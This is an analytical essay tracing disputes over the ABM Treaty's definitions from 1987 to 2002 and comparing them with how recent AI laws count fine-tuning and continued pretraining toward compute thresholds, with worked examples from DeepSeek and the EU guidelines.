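Shevardnadze's admission in 1989 settled the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but not the one over lasers and other new technology, where the two governments disagreed about what the treaty's words meant rather than about facts. Congress tried to end that disagreement by restricting what the American government could do. Negotiators tried to replace the disputed words with numbers, first for lasers and later for defences against shorter-range missiles.

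### Congress and the narrow interpretation

In 1987 Senators Carl Levin and Sam Nunn won an amendment to the annual defence bill. It became section 225 of *Public Law 100-180* (1987), enacted that December. The section barred the Defense Department from developing or testing ABM systems or components except in ways consistent with a report that SDI's managers had sent to Congress in April. SDI was still following the narrow interpretation at the time, so the section ruled out any test that needed the broad one. It also barred the Pentagon from buying parts for such a test, including "any modified space launch vehicle".

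Section 225 does not mention the ABM Treaty or either interpretation of it. This omission was a useful compromise because a senator could vote for the limit without deciding what Soviet negotiators had meant in 1971. But the limit covered only money from the 1988 budget and earlier ones, so Congress would have to keep renewing it.

Some senators also wanted to settle the constitutional question Nunn had raised about reinterpreting a treaty after the Senate had approved it. *The Treaty Power* (Biden and Ritch 1989) describes their effort. It is a partisan account, because Joseph Biden, then a senator from Delaware, led the effort and John Ritch worked on it for the Foreign Relations Committee. Biden first sponsored a resolution declaring that only the narrow interpretation was valid. It never reached the Senate floor, partly because the funding limit had already stopped the administration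 from acting on the broad interpretation.

A better opportunity came with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which needed the Senate's consent in 1988. The Senate attached a condition with four parts:

1. The United States will interpret the treaty according to the understanding that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate gave its consent.
2. That understanding rests first on the treaty's text and the Senate's resolution, and second on authoritative statements by the president and his representatives.
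3. The United States will not adopt a different interpretation unless the Senate consents to a new treaty or protocol, or Congress passes a law.
4. If the president and the Senate had no shared understanding on some point, ordinary American law governs it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty* reported that Republican Arlen Specter called the measure's adoption "an unconditional surrender by the Administration". The Republican leader, Bob Dole, voted for the measure but said the administration had not endorsed the compromise.

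Reagan rejected the constitutional claim in a message to the Senate, published by the Reagan Library (1988). He objected that the condition ranked statements to senators above the negotiating record and the parties' later practice. He argued that a treaty could then have "one meaning under international law and another under domestic law". But he promised not to change the interpretation of the INF Treaty that his officials had presented.

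Reagan's objection has some merit, since the condition could hold the United States to a stricter rule than its treaty partner. Biden and his allies accepted that risk to stop a president from loosening a treaty's terms alone. The condition formally applied only to the INF Treaty and did not change the ABM Treaty's status. Ten years later, in a resolution printed in the Congressional Record (1998), the Senate affirmed that the same principles applied to all treaties.

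The broad interpretation lasted until the next Democratic presidency. In July 1993 Thomas Graham, the acting director of the arms control agency, wrote to the Senate that the narrow interpretation "is the correct interpretation". *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation* (Malamud 1993) quotes the letter, in which Graham wrote that the ban in Article V applied "without regard to the technology utilized".

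Clinton gave up little by changing the official interpretation. The Clinton Administration's *Presidential Decisions on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Theater Ballistic Missile Defenses*, a fact sheet on its policy review, ranked defences against shorter-range missiles first and research on advanced technologies third. As in 1972 and 1985, Washington's reading of the treaty matched the weapons it wanted. Because Clinton had made the change without a new agreement with Russia, a later president could try to reverse it, within whatever limits Congress set.

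### A boundary for lasers

Soviet negotiators had been offering definitions since the spring of 1986. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* describes a proposal that would have allowed work on space-based defences up to the building of mock-ups. The proposal still separated permitted from prohibited work by stage, as in the argument over laboratories at Reykjavik.

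In early 1987 Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist whose commission had doubted that beam weapons were near, suggested to Paul Nitze a line based on what a device could do. In the Office of the Historian's record of their conversation, Nitze repeated the idea back in steps:

1. List the technologies that rest on other physical principles, including lasers, particle beams and kinetic weapons.
2. Where necessary, divide them further, for example into lasers that fire continuously and lasers that fire in pulses.
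3. Set a "quantitative boundary" for each major component.
4. Below the boundary, let both sides test freely.
5. Above it, apply the treaty's restrictions on testing "in an ABM mode", and agree on what that phrase means for the new devices.
6. Consider separate rules for sensors.

Velikhov said Nitze had understood him precisely. Under this scheme, either side could test a laser above the boundary outdoors on the ground, but not in space.

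American officials were already considering a similar idea. James Timbie, a State Department official, had met SDI's new chief scientist, Allan Mense, at the start of January. Timbie's *Memorandum From the Special Assistant to the Deputy Secretary of State* (1987) reports that Mense would identify a laser capable of missile defence by its power (a few megawatts) and the width of its optics (about 5 metres). For pulsed lasers he would use the energy in each pulse. Mense had staff working on exact figures, so the idea had technical support within SDI, the programme it would restrict.

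Velikhov preferred to measure a laser's brightness, which is how much power it concentrates into a narrow beam. For an ideal laser, the two approaches are related:

brightness ∝ power × (mirror diameter)² ÷ (wavelength)²

At a given wavelength, a 2-megawatt laser with a 5-metre mirror is therefore as bright as an 8-megawatt laser with a 2.5-metre mirror. A limit on power alone would cover only the second, though both could do similar damage at a distance. A treaty would have to limit brightness, or limit both power and mirror size and specify whether a laser counted as a component when it exceeded either limit or only when it exceeded both.

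Nitze drafted a version for Shultz that January. He left most of the figures blank, writing "10ⁿ watts" for a continuous laser in space and a higher power for one on the ground. He did suggest a threshold for kinetic weapons in space, which was the ability to accelerate to more than 3 kilometres per second. Testing against an object already in orbit would not count as testing in an ABM mode. The status of an interceptor like the one the Pentagon wanted for Delta 181 would then have depended mainly on its speed, rather than on the chain of legal judgments that Nitze later found unconvincing.

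The draft also avoided the dispute over Article V. The administration held that Article V did not restrict tests of new technology, and Nitze did not ask it to change that position. Article VI forbade giving other missiles, launchers and radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, and he proposed that both sides extend it to new devices that could replace the old components. Each government could then keep its view of what the negotiators had agreed in 1972 and still know which tests were allowed.

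John Rhinelander, the 1972 delegation's legal adviser, liked the approach because it addressed what he considered the real issue, "what is a component". But according to the Office of the Historian's record of his talk with Nitze, they disagreed about tests of devices that the two sides had not yet agreed were components. Nitze thought neither side had to limit such tests. Rhinelander thought "a rule of reason" should apply, so that a device close to doing a radar's job would count as a component even without an agreement.

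### Weinberger and Shultz on "Option C"

By February the idea had become "Option C", one of four arms control options that officials prepared for Reagan. The State Department supported it. The United States would promise to stay in the ABM Treaty through 1996, and the two sides would set limits on laser power, mirror size and interceptor speed. Sensors other than radars would have no limits unless a test combined them with a weapon. After 1996 either side could deploy defences unless the two had agreed otherwise.

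Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, opposed negotiating about what the treaty prohibited. According to the State Department's minutes of the 3 February meeting, he argued that if the United States did so, "we will eventually have to prohibit something", and he did not know what that could be. Under the broad interpretation, everything short of deployment was already legal, so any list of banned tests would be a loss. He also said that new prohibitions would almost certainly be unverifiable.

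Shultz answered that they needed "to see if there is anything" they could give up. He said the administration could not discuss the matter even internally, so it could not prepare to negotiate. If the Soviets found out, they would be "in clover". They could keep pressing for an agreement, knowing that Washington would never make one. The note-taker warned that this last part of the reply was a reconstruction and might be wrong.

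A week later Shultz himself refused to discuss Option C, because he expected the discussion to leak. Weinberger wanted to debate it immediately, and said there was no need for "haggling with the Soviets over how many watts" a laser might have. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the arms control agency, thought the option would have been good in 1981 but was now "a swamp".

The staff paper for that second meeting, printed with the State Department's minutes, gave a preliminary assessment that American intelligence would have "very low confidence" of even detecting tests of many of these devices in space. Measuring a laser's power to better than a factor of two would be difficult. If an analyst estimated 3 megawatts, the true figure might be anywhere from 1.5 to 6, so the estimate would not show whether the laser was within a limit of 4. Washington had found the same precision inadequate for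 judging the size of Soviet underground nuclear tests.

This was a serious objection to Option C, but it also applied to the narrow interpretation, which required each side to judge whether a device the other had tested in space was capable enough to be a component, without a numerical threshold to compare its estimate with. Only the broad interpretation avoided the problem, since it left nothing to verify until one side deployed a weapon.

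The paper gave two further reasons for caution, both about Congress. Critics might take an offer to negotiate as proof that the broad interpretation was wrong, and Congress might hold SDI to the proposed limits before Moscow had agreed to them. The administration had already announced that the treaty had a "legally correct" meaning, so it found it awkward to negotiate one. The official line was that both sides knew what they had signed, and the staff acknowledged that this position was meant to preserve as much freedom for SDI as possible.

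Reagan took Weinberger's side. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 261*, from February 1987, told negotiators not to let the Soviets think that the United States would accept new limits on SDI, whether by renegotiating the treaty or by "clarifying the terms of a 15 year old treaty". The negotiators could ask questions and identify where the two sides disagreed.

It is unclear whether the Soviet government would have agreed to thresholds. In March, Roald Sagdeyev, the head of the Soviet space research institute, told the American physicist Sidney Drell that the two countries should find modern equivalents of the treaty's components. Sensors of all kinds would replace radars, space stations would count as launchers, and beam weapons would count as interceptors. But according to an American official's summary in a State Department note, the formal Soviet position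 that month was that the treaty prohibited every component not listed in Article II. The Soviet government would allow laboratory research as a concession, but wanted to ban all testing of components in space.

Gorbachev moved closer to the scientists' position in April, when he suggested that experts from both countries "agree on the list of devices" to keep out of space. The two governments had set up a working group in Geneva in January to discuss what the treaty permitted. The group had achieved nothing by September, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the US government still officially held to the broad interpretation.

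Thresholds might have hindered SDI very little. Drell told Nitze that for about ten years neither interpretation would delay the necessary research. A space interceptor's guidance package weighed some 20 pounds, and engineers had to reduce it to about 2 before the weapon was practical. That was mostly laboratory work. Drell thought the Pentagon wanted tests in space to impress officials and Congress. Nitze's contacts in the programme disagreed, but they refused to give him details when he asked which tests needed the broad interpretation.

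A number would not have settled every case either. In NSDD 313, which the Reagan Library has published, Reagan instructed American negotiators to reject a Soviet proposal to classify radars by their measurable features. Satellites could observe those features, but the administration thought the features gave "only ambiguous conclusions" about whether a radar was for missile defence or early warning, so an analyst had to consider the other systems around it. The United States had made the same argument about the Krasnoyarsk radar, and it would have applied equally to a laser just under its power limit.

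### Short-range defences and the agreements of 1997

The next dispute over definitions concerned defences against shorter-range missiles. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot batteries had limited success against them. The United States then gave more attention to theatre missile defences, which protect troops and allies from missiles of less than intercontinental range. The ABM Treaty did not limit these defences as long as they could not counter strategic missiles, but it did not define a strategic missile.

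The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, last updated in April 2000, explains why the old understanding of which missiles were strategic no longer worked. In 1972 the two governments had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By the 1990s both had retired such weapons, while China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. Under a 1,400-kilometre threshold, a defence against the Chinese missile would have counted as an ABM system.

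Talks began in November 1993. The United States proposed counting an interceptor as an ABM interceptor only if it had *demonstrated* the ability to destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. That was roughly the peak speed of the Chinese missile, and modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. Russia wanted to count any interceptor *capable* of hitting a target moving at 3 kilometres per second, whether or not anyone had tested it that way, and any interceptor that itself flew faster than 3. Russian officials feared that the United States would use advanced theatre defences against Russia's strategic missiles.

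They had technical grounds for this. The Russian analyst Arbatov observes in *The ABM Treaty and theatre ballistic missile defence* that the threshold between theatre and strategic missiles is "not technically clear-cut" and that the defences against them overlap.

Each side's numbers also suited its interests. The US Army's new interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second and would have met a limit of 3, but the two designs the Navy was considering for wide-area defence would have exceeded it, at between 4 and 4.8. The United States therefore refused a general speed limit, and the talks remained stuck on faster interceptors until Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, met in Helsinki in March 1997. Their governments signed the resulting agreements that September, together with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

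| | Interceptors up to 3 km/s | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Longest-range target allowed in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Status if tests stay within those limits | Automatically outside the ABM Treaty | Each government judges for itself whether the system complies |
| Interceptors based in space | Not covered, because the parties treat them all as faster than 3 km/s | Banned |

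The figure of 3 kilometres per second divided two sets of rules, though some American critics misread it as a speed limit. Above that speed, the parties had not agreed on when a defence became an ABM system, so each would apply the treaty and a classified 1978 definition of testing "in an ABM mode" to its own programmes. This gave the United States freedom over speed, and in return Russia got limits on targets, a ban on interceptors in space, regular exchanges of information, and statements of American plans, which Washington could change.

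The negotiators drafted the ban on interceptors in space more carefully. A weapon in orbit that could hit a theatre missile could also hit a strategic one, which spends longer above the atmosphere. Because no test could separate permitted weapons from forbidden ones, the negotiators banned both kinds, including space-based lasers, expressly to prevent "ambiguous situations or misunderstandings".

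Other parts of the new text created further ambiguities. The parties promised to consult about faster systems as the technology changed. The Clinton administration said this gave Russia no veto, but some Russian observers thought both sides had to agree before the United States could deploy such a system. The parties also promised not to deploy theatre defences that posed a "realistic threat" to each other's strategic forces. American arms control advocates pointed out that this was a weaker test than Article VI, which forbade giving even one interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile. They added that a defence tested against targets at 5 kilometres per second would still have some capability against targets at 7.

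Many Republicans in Congress objected for the opposite reason. They feared that the Pentagon would weaken its interceptors to avoid arguments with Moscow, and some did not want to save the treaty at all. Clinton agreed under pressure to submit the agreements to the Senate, but only after the Russian parliament had approved START II, a treaty to reduce strategic weapons. The parliament approved it in April 2000, but Clinton left office without submitting the agreements, and they never entered into force.

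### The American withdrawal

In January 2000 the United States, which by then wanted to defend its whole territory against a small attack, gave Russia a draft protocol to the ABM Treaty that would allow 100 interceptors in Alaska. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'* shows that American negotiators tried to reassure Russia by arguing that it could easily overwhelm so small a defence. According to NTI, the United States acknowledged that its planned system would contravene the treaty as it stood. It was asking for an amendment rather than claiming that the text already allowed the system.

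George W. Bush, who took office in 2001, wanted to move beyond the treaty, but his administration also avoided reinterpreting it. In July 2001 a Pentagon review group found that planned tests could violate the treaty, for example by using a ship's radar to track long-range targets. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, said that if the United States and Russia could not agree on changes, the Pentagon would postpone or modify the tests. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, said the United States was "certainly not going to breach the Treaty".

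Bush and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, failed to reach an agreement in November. On 13 December Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Putin called the decision a "mistake" but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia announced that it was withdrawing from START II.

Clearer definitions would not have prevented this. The planned interceptors used traditional technology, so an operational base in Alaska to protect the whole country would have broken the treaty's basic limits on deployment under either interpretation. Reagan's staff had told him in February 1987 that SDI's goal was exactly the kind of defence the treaty was meant to block. They wrote that whatever the United States did about interpretation, it would "always have to deal with that basic incompatibility".

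Definitions could have helped more in 1987, when the United States had nothing ready to deploy and the argument over testing was holding up cuts in nuclear weapons. With agreed thresholds, both governments would have known which experiments to expect, and the cuts might have been easier to negotiate. But even Option C, the most ambitious attempt at clarity, would have kept the United States in the treaty only through 1996.

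## How AI laws since 2023 count fine-tuning and continued pretraining

In 1987 Reagan's officials considered limiting lasers by power and mirror size, but Reagan kept them from negotiating the figures. Since 2023, legislators writing AI laws have set numerical compute thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, above which a developer must report to the government, assess risks or publish a safety plan. None of these laws caps the size of a model, but a treaty that did would probably borrow their wording, which matters as much as the figure. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count only pretraining or later stages too.

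| Law | Threshold (operations) | Training after the first run | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | No rule | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Counts, under the word "cumulative" | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶, and a cost above $100 million | Separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning a model already covered | Vetoed |
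| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Counts | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | 10²⁶ | Counts | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10²⁶ | Counts | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The American order and California's vetoed bill

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, imposed reporting duties for any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order did not mention fine-tuning. "Trained using" could mean all the computation that shaped the model's parameters, or only the computation in one continuous job.

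The commerce secretary could set more detailed technical conditions but had not done so when President Trump revoked the order. The gap caused no known dispute, since no known model had reached 10²⁶ by the end of 2024. A later Trump administration order set up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" but gave no figure. It left the figure to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

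California's legislature wrote a rule for fine-tuning in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning a model below the threshold would apparently not have counted. But the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of "a trained covered model or covered model derivative". A regulator could have replied that further training of a smaller model was therefore not "fine-tuning" in the bill's sense, but additional training that counted towards the ordinary threshold. Agreed Statement D had led to a similar dispute, because once drafters write a special provision for one case,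 lawyers can argue about whether the general provision covers the others.

The bill's cost test priced computation at the average market rate for cloud computing "at the start of training", so a developer who trained a model in two stages a year apart might have had two starting dates and two prices.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 used a broader test, covering any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This test followed the bill's purpose more closely, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance to know whether the bill applied.

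### The European Union's cumulative count

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Article 51(2) presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this class when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ operations. A provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

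Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, clarifies the meaning of "cumulative". The count includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital names pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, but it introduces them with the words "such as", so nobody could plausibly read the list as complete. The American negotiators of the ABM Treaty wanted "currently consisting of" to have the same effect in 1972.

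The recital left open whether even a trivial amount of fine-tuning counts. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines that it published that July. As a general rule, providers should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, and in particular everything that directly updated its parameters. They may leave out several other kinds of work:

- testing that does not improve the model
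- exploratory research that only teaches engineers a better method
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts during reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations to save memory

Separate rules cover synthetic data and the teacher models used in distillation.

In the guidelines, the European Commission also acknowledges that it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it defines a model broadly. A model starts with "the large pre-training run", and anything the provider later does to it, even after release, is part of the same model.

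Three months earlier, the Commission's own AI Office had proposed a different reading of the same Act. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) presumed that a provider that modified its own model with more than about 3 × 10²⁴ operations had made a distinct model, at least for the duties on systemic risk. Suppose a company pretrained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and later added 4 × 10²⁴. It would have had two models to assess separately under the April draft, but it has one under the July text.

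The July guidelines do not make clear whether continued pretraining starts a new model. They define a large pretraining run as a foundational run on a large amount of data to build general capabilities. Further training on trillions of tokens of general text could fit that definition and start a new model, or it could be later development of the old one. Either way, the total counted toward the threshold is the same, because a provider that starts from existing weights must include the computation that produced them.

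The recital's phrase "prior to deployment" leaves a smaller doubt. If a company releases a model at 9 × 10²⁴ operations and then trains it for another 2 × 10²⁴, a lawyer could argue that the later training does not count because it came after deployment. The Commission would probably disagree, since it expects providers to track computation throughout the model's life. Also, all of the updated version's training took place before that version was released.

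The guidelines are not legally binding, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The United States and the Soviet Union had no equivalent court, and their Standing Consultative Commission could not impose an interpretation on either government.

The 10²⁵ threshold may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review of it was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended the Act in July, and the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) do not include the threshold. The Commission has been able to fine providers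 of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

### When another company does the further training

The July guidelines apply a different rule when one company modifies another's model. The modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The European Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training computation, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

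The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more computation, so a fixed number would have been more easily reached by those who modify larger models. The Commission admits that few modifications were large enough to qualify in 2025 and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

The two rules can give different results for the same amount of training. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and further training adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵. If the original company does the extra training, its model crosses the threshold. If an unrelated company does it, that company would not normally become a provider, because the addition is only 31 per cent of the original. The original company's own model is still at 8 × 10²⁴, so apparently neither company has the duties that come with crossing the threshold,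 even though the modified model is above it.

The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative. A treaty drafter would need to settle this in advance, since one threshold applies to a model and the other to a company. If a treaty bound states, a government would presumably be responsible for both companies when both were on its territory. The problem would arise again if the original developer and the modifier were in different countries.

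In the guidelines, "training compute" means the cumulative total for models with systemic risk, but for other models it means only the computation that directly updated the parameters. The one-third rule therefore measures a modification against a different kind of total depending on the original model's legal class.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, unlike SB 1047, explicitly adds later training to the total. New York and Illinois copied the definition. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says this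 wording was taken "nearly verbatim" from California. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* also reads both laws as counting the original run and later training together.

New York's original act, as the legislature passed it, required a computing cost above $100 million and separately covered models distilled from frontier models. An amendment removed both provisions. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Illinois followed on 6 July, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports.

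This is the clearest counting rule in any of the American laws, and it settles the question that Executive Order 14110 left open. None of the three laws names continued pretraining, which presumably counts as one of the "other material modifications". It is still unclear whether fine-tuning must be material to count. The word "material" might describe only the unnamed modifications, so that all fine-tuning counts, or the word "other" might imply that fine-tuning must be material too. The first reading is simpler, and the second would spare a developer from adding up very small adjustments.

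It is also unclear whose computation counts. New York's law defines a "frontier developer" as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition. If a company adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations to another company's model of 8 × 10²⁵, the resulting model has taken 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train. But the company used less than a third of those, so the law probably doesn't cover it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, with "computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition. That could mean all the computing power used to train the model or only the part that person used.

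An Illinois senate amendment dealt with this more directly. It excused the original developer when an unaffiliated person modified the model, and made the modifier responsible if they met the definition for the new version. The enacted definition has no such clause. The omission could mean that legislators rejected the idea, or that they thought the remaining words already covered it. American lawyers had the same argument about the ABM Treaty's missing reference to "other devices". Sofaer thought the Soviets had refused to include it, while Nunn thought it was unnecessary.

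The laws also use a second, non-numerical boundary. A developer must publish a new transparency report before it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. New York and Illinois require large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. Two companies could therefore make the same change and disagree about whether it requires a new report, even though each follows its published policy. This resembles the 1997 agreements on faster interceptors, which let each government judge its own systems. Such discretion is easier to accept from companies that answer to the same state authorities than from rival governments.

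These questions will soon matter to more companies. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations. They cite projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Why the boundary is hard to draw

A law that treated pretraining and fine-tuning differently would need a test to tell them apart. Both use the same arithmetic, so the test would have to be based on the amount of training, the data or the purpose.

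The amount of compute is the easiest difference between fine-tuning and pretraining to measure, and historically it was very large. Pistillo and Villalobos cite estimates that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. In three well-known families of fine-tuned models they examine, the figure was below 10 per cent. While the gap was that wide, it made little difference whether a law counted fine-tuning.

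Data is a less reliable way to tell pretraining from fine-tuning. Pretraining usually uses a broad collection of text, and fine-tuning uses a smaller set chosen for a task. But a developer can continue training on general text, or mix code and mathematics into the last part of pretraining, so there is no clear point at which the data becomes specialised.

A test based on the purpose of the training comes closest to what legislators care about. Pistillo and Villalobos want to separate legitimate fine-tuning from "disguised model retraining", in which a developer uses further general training to build a more capable model without crossing the compute threshold. But a developer may use one stage of training both to make a model follow instructions better and to help it solve harder problems. An inspector could check the number of operations more easily than the reason for them. The ABM Treaty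 raised the same problem by exempting radars meant for tracking objects in space.

### What DeepSeek counted

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of one training run in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3. The report put the training cost at $5.576 million, assuming that an hour on one Nvidia H800 chip cost $2. It stated that this figure covered only the official training and left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data, but news reports often treated it as the cost of creating the model.

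| What an observer includes | Chip-hours in total |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2.664 million |
| Also the training that let it handle longer texts | 2.783 million |
| Also fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.788 million |
| Also earlier research and experiments | Not published |

DeepSeek disclosed what it had excluded, and each total has a reasonable use. An engineer who wants to repeat the final training needs the third figure, while an investor who wants to know what it takes to become a competitor needs the fourth. The EU's guidelines would also exclude most of the experiments, because they added to the engineers' knowledge but not to the values in the model's parameters.

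A treaty could reasonably choose otherwise, depending on its purpose. The experiments would be highly relevant to limiting how fast a country's AI improves, but less relevant to identifying a powerful model. The model used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took roughly 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. For the total to reach that threshold, the experiments would have needed about twice as much computation as the official run.

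DeepSeek's later publications show how quickly the stages after pretraining can grow and how a developer can build new models on an old base. The company made its reasoning model R1 from the V3 base, mainly through reinforcement learning. In August 2025 it continued training the same base to make V3.1. It later trained V3.1 further to make V3.2.

| Later training | Published amount | Share of V3's pretraining |
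|---|---|---|
| V3's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 chip-hours | 0.2% |
| R1 | 147,000 chip-hours | 5.5% |
| Continued training for V3.1 | 839 billion tokens | 5.7% |
| Continued training for V3.2 | 946 billion tokens | 6.4% |
| V3.2's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Stated only as a share | More than 10% |

The shares based on tokens are approximate because longer texts need more computation per token. R1 was a separate branch, but the last three rows all contributed to V3.2 and together come to more than 22 per cent of the original pretraining. Under a rule applied to each stage separately, no stage would have reached a fifth.

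At some companies, reinforcement learning may already use as much computation as pretraining. When the American company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", but it did not publish the number of operations. If the two stages used equal amounts of computation, a law that counted only pretraining would have missed half of the total. Most leading developers publish too little for outsiders to calculate this share.

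### The 15 per cent rule

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adding the computation used for fine-tuning to a model's total only if it exceeds 15 per cent of the computation used to train the original model, whether "in one instance or in the aggregate".

They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that would produce a detectable improvement. Their measure is loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. From a 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla, by Hoffmann and colleagues, they estimated that loss varies by about 1 per cent through chance. A fall of 2 per cent, or two standard deviations, would therefore be a real improvement with about 95 per cent confidence. They then assumed that loss falls with computation C as

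loss ∝ C^(−0.15)

To find how much more computation a 2 per cent fall requires, one solves for the ratio of the new amount to the old:

C₂ ÷ C₁ = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The answer is 14.4 per cent more computation, which they round up to 15.

The rule has practical advantages. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, which is more than any regulator could follow. Fifteen per cent of a 10²⁶-operation training run would have cost over $15 million, so the rule would affect only large organisations. It would also exclude the modest fine-tuning that makes a model follow human preferences.

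The derived threshold depends heavily on the exponent. The influential *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) found an exponent of about 0.05, which would put the threshold at 50 per cent. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) refitted the Chinchilla data and obtained figures that imply an exponent of about 0.18, which would put the threshold at 12 per cent.

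A more basic problem is that the exponent of 0.15 describes only part of the loss. In the Chinchilla equation, loss has a floor of about 1.69 that no amount of training can remove, and the exponent applies only above it. By this equation, Chinchilla's own loss was about 1.94, of which only 0.25 was reducible. A 2 per cent fall in the total is about 0.04, or nearly a sixth of the reducible part, and would take roughly three times the original computation, not 1.144 times.

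Tripling a model's training can change it meaningfully. The scaling law describes more training on general text, whereas fine-tuning uses selected data and reinforcement learning rewards success at particular tasks. Either can greatly improve a model's performance without much effect on how well it predicts ordinary text. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite one method, UL2R, that drastically improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pretraining computation. DeepSeek used about 5.5 per cent to make R1 a much stronger reasoner than its base model.

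The 15 per cent line is therefore easier to defend as a convention than as a scientific finding. Treaties often use such lines, including the 3 kilometres per second line in the 1997 missile agreements. But a government that objected to a rival's 14 per cent modification could reasonably argue that the line was meant to track capability and did not.

The proposal's example is hard to follow. Pistillo and Villalobos write that, under their rule, models developed with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall within the American threshold of 10²⁶. Yet fine-tuning such a model with 15 per cent of its original training compute brings the total only to about 1.7 × 10²⁵. They may have calculated 15 per cent of the threshold instead. If a treaty contained the same rule and example, the parties could disagree about which one to follow.

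### Two models near the line

Suppose two governments agree to a limit of 10²⁶ operations per model. Everyone accepts that one developer trained a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and continued its training with another 3 × 10²⁵, and that a second developer started with 9.5 × 10²⁵ and added 1 × 10²⁵.

| Counting rule | 8 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ + 1 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Each run stands alone | Under | Under |
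| Add all stages | 1.1 × 10²⁶: over | 1.05 × 10²⁶: over |
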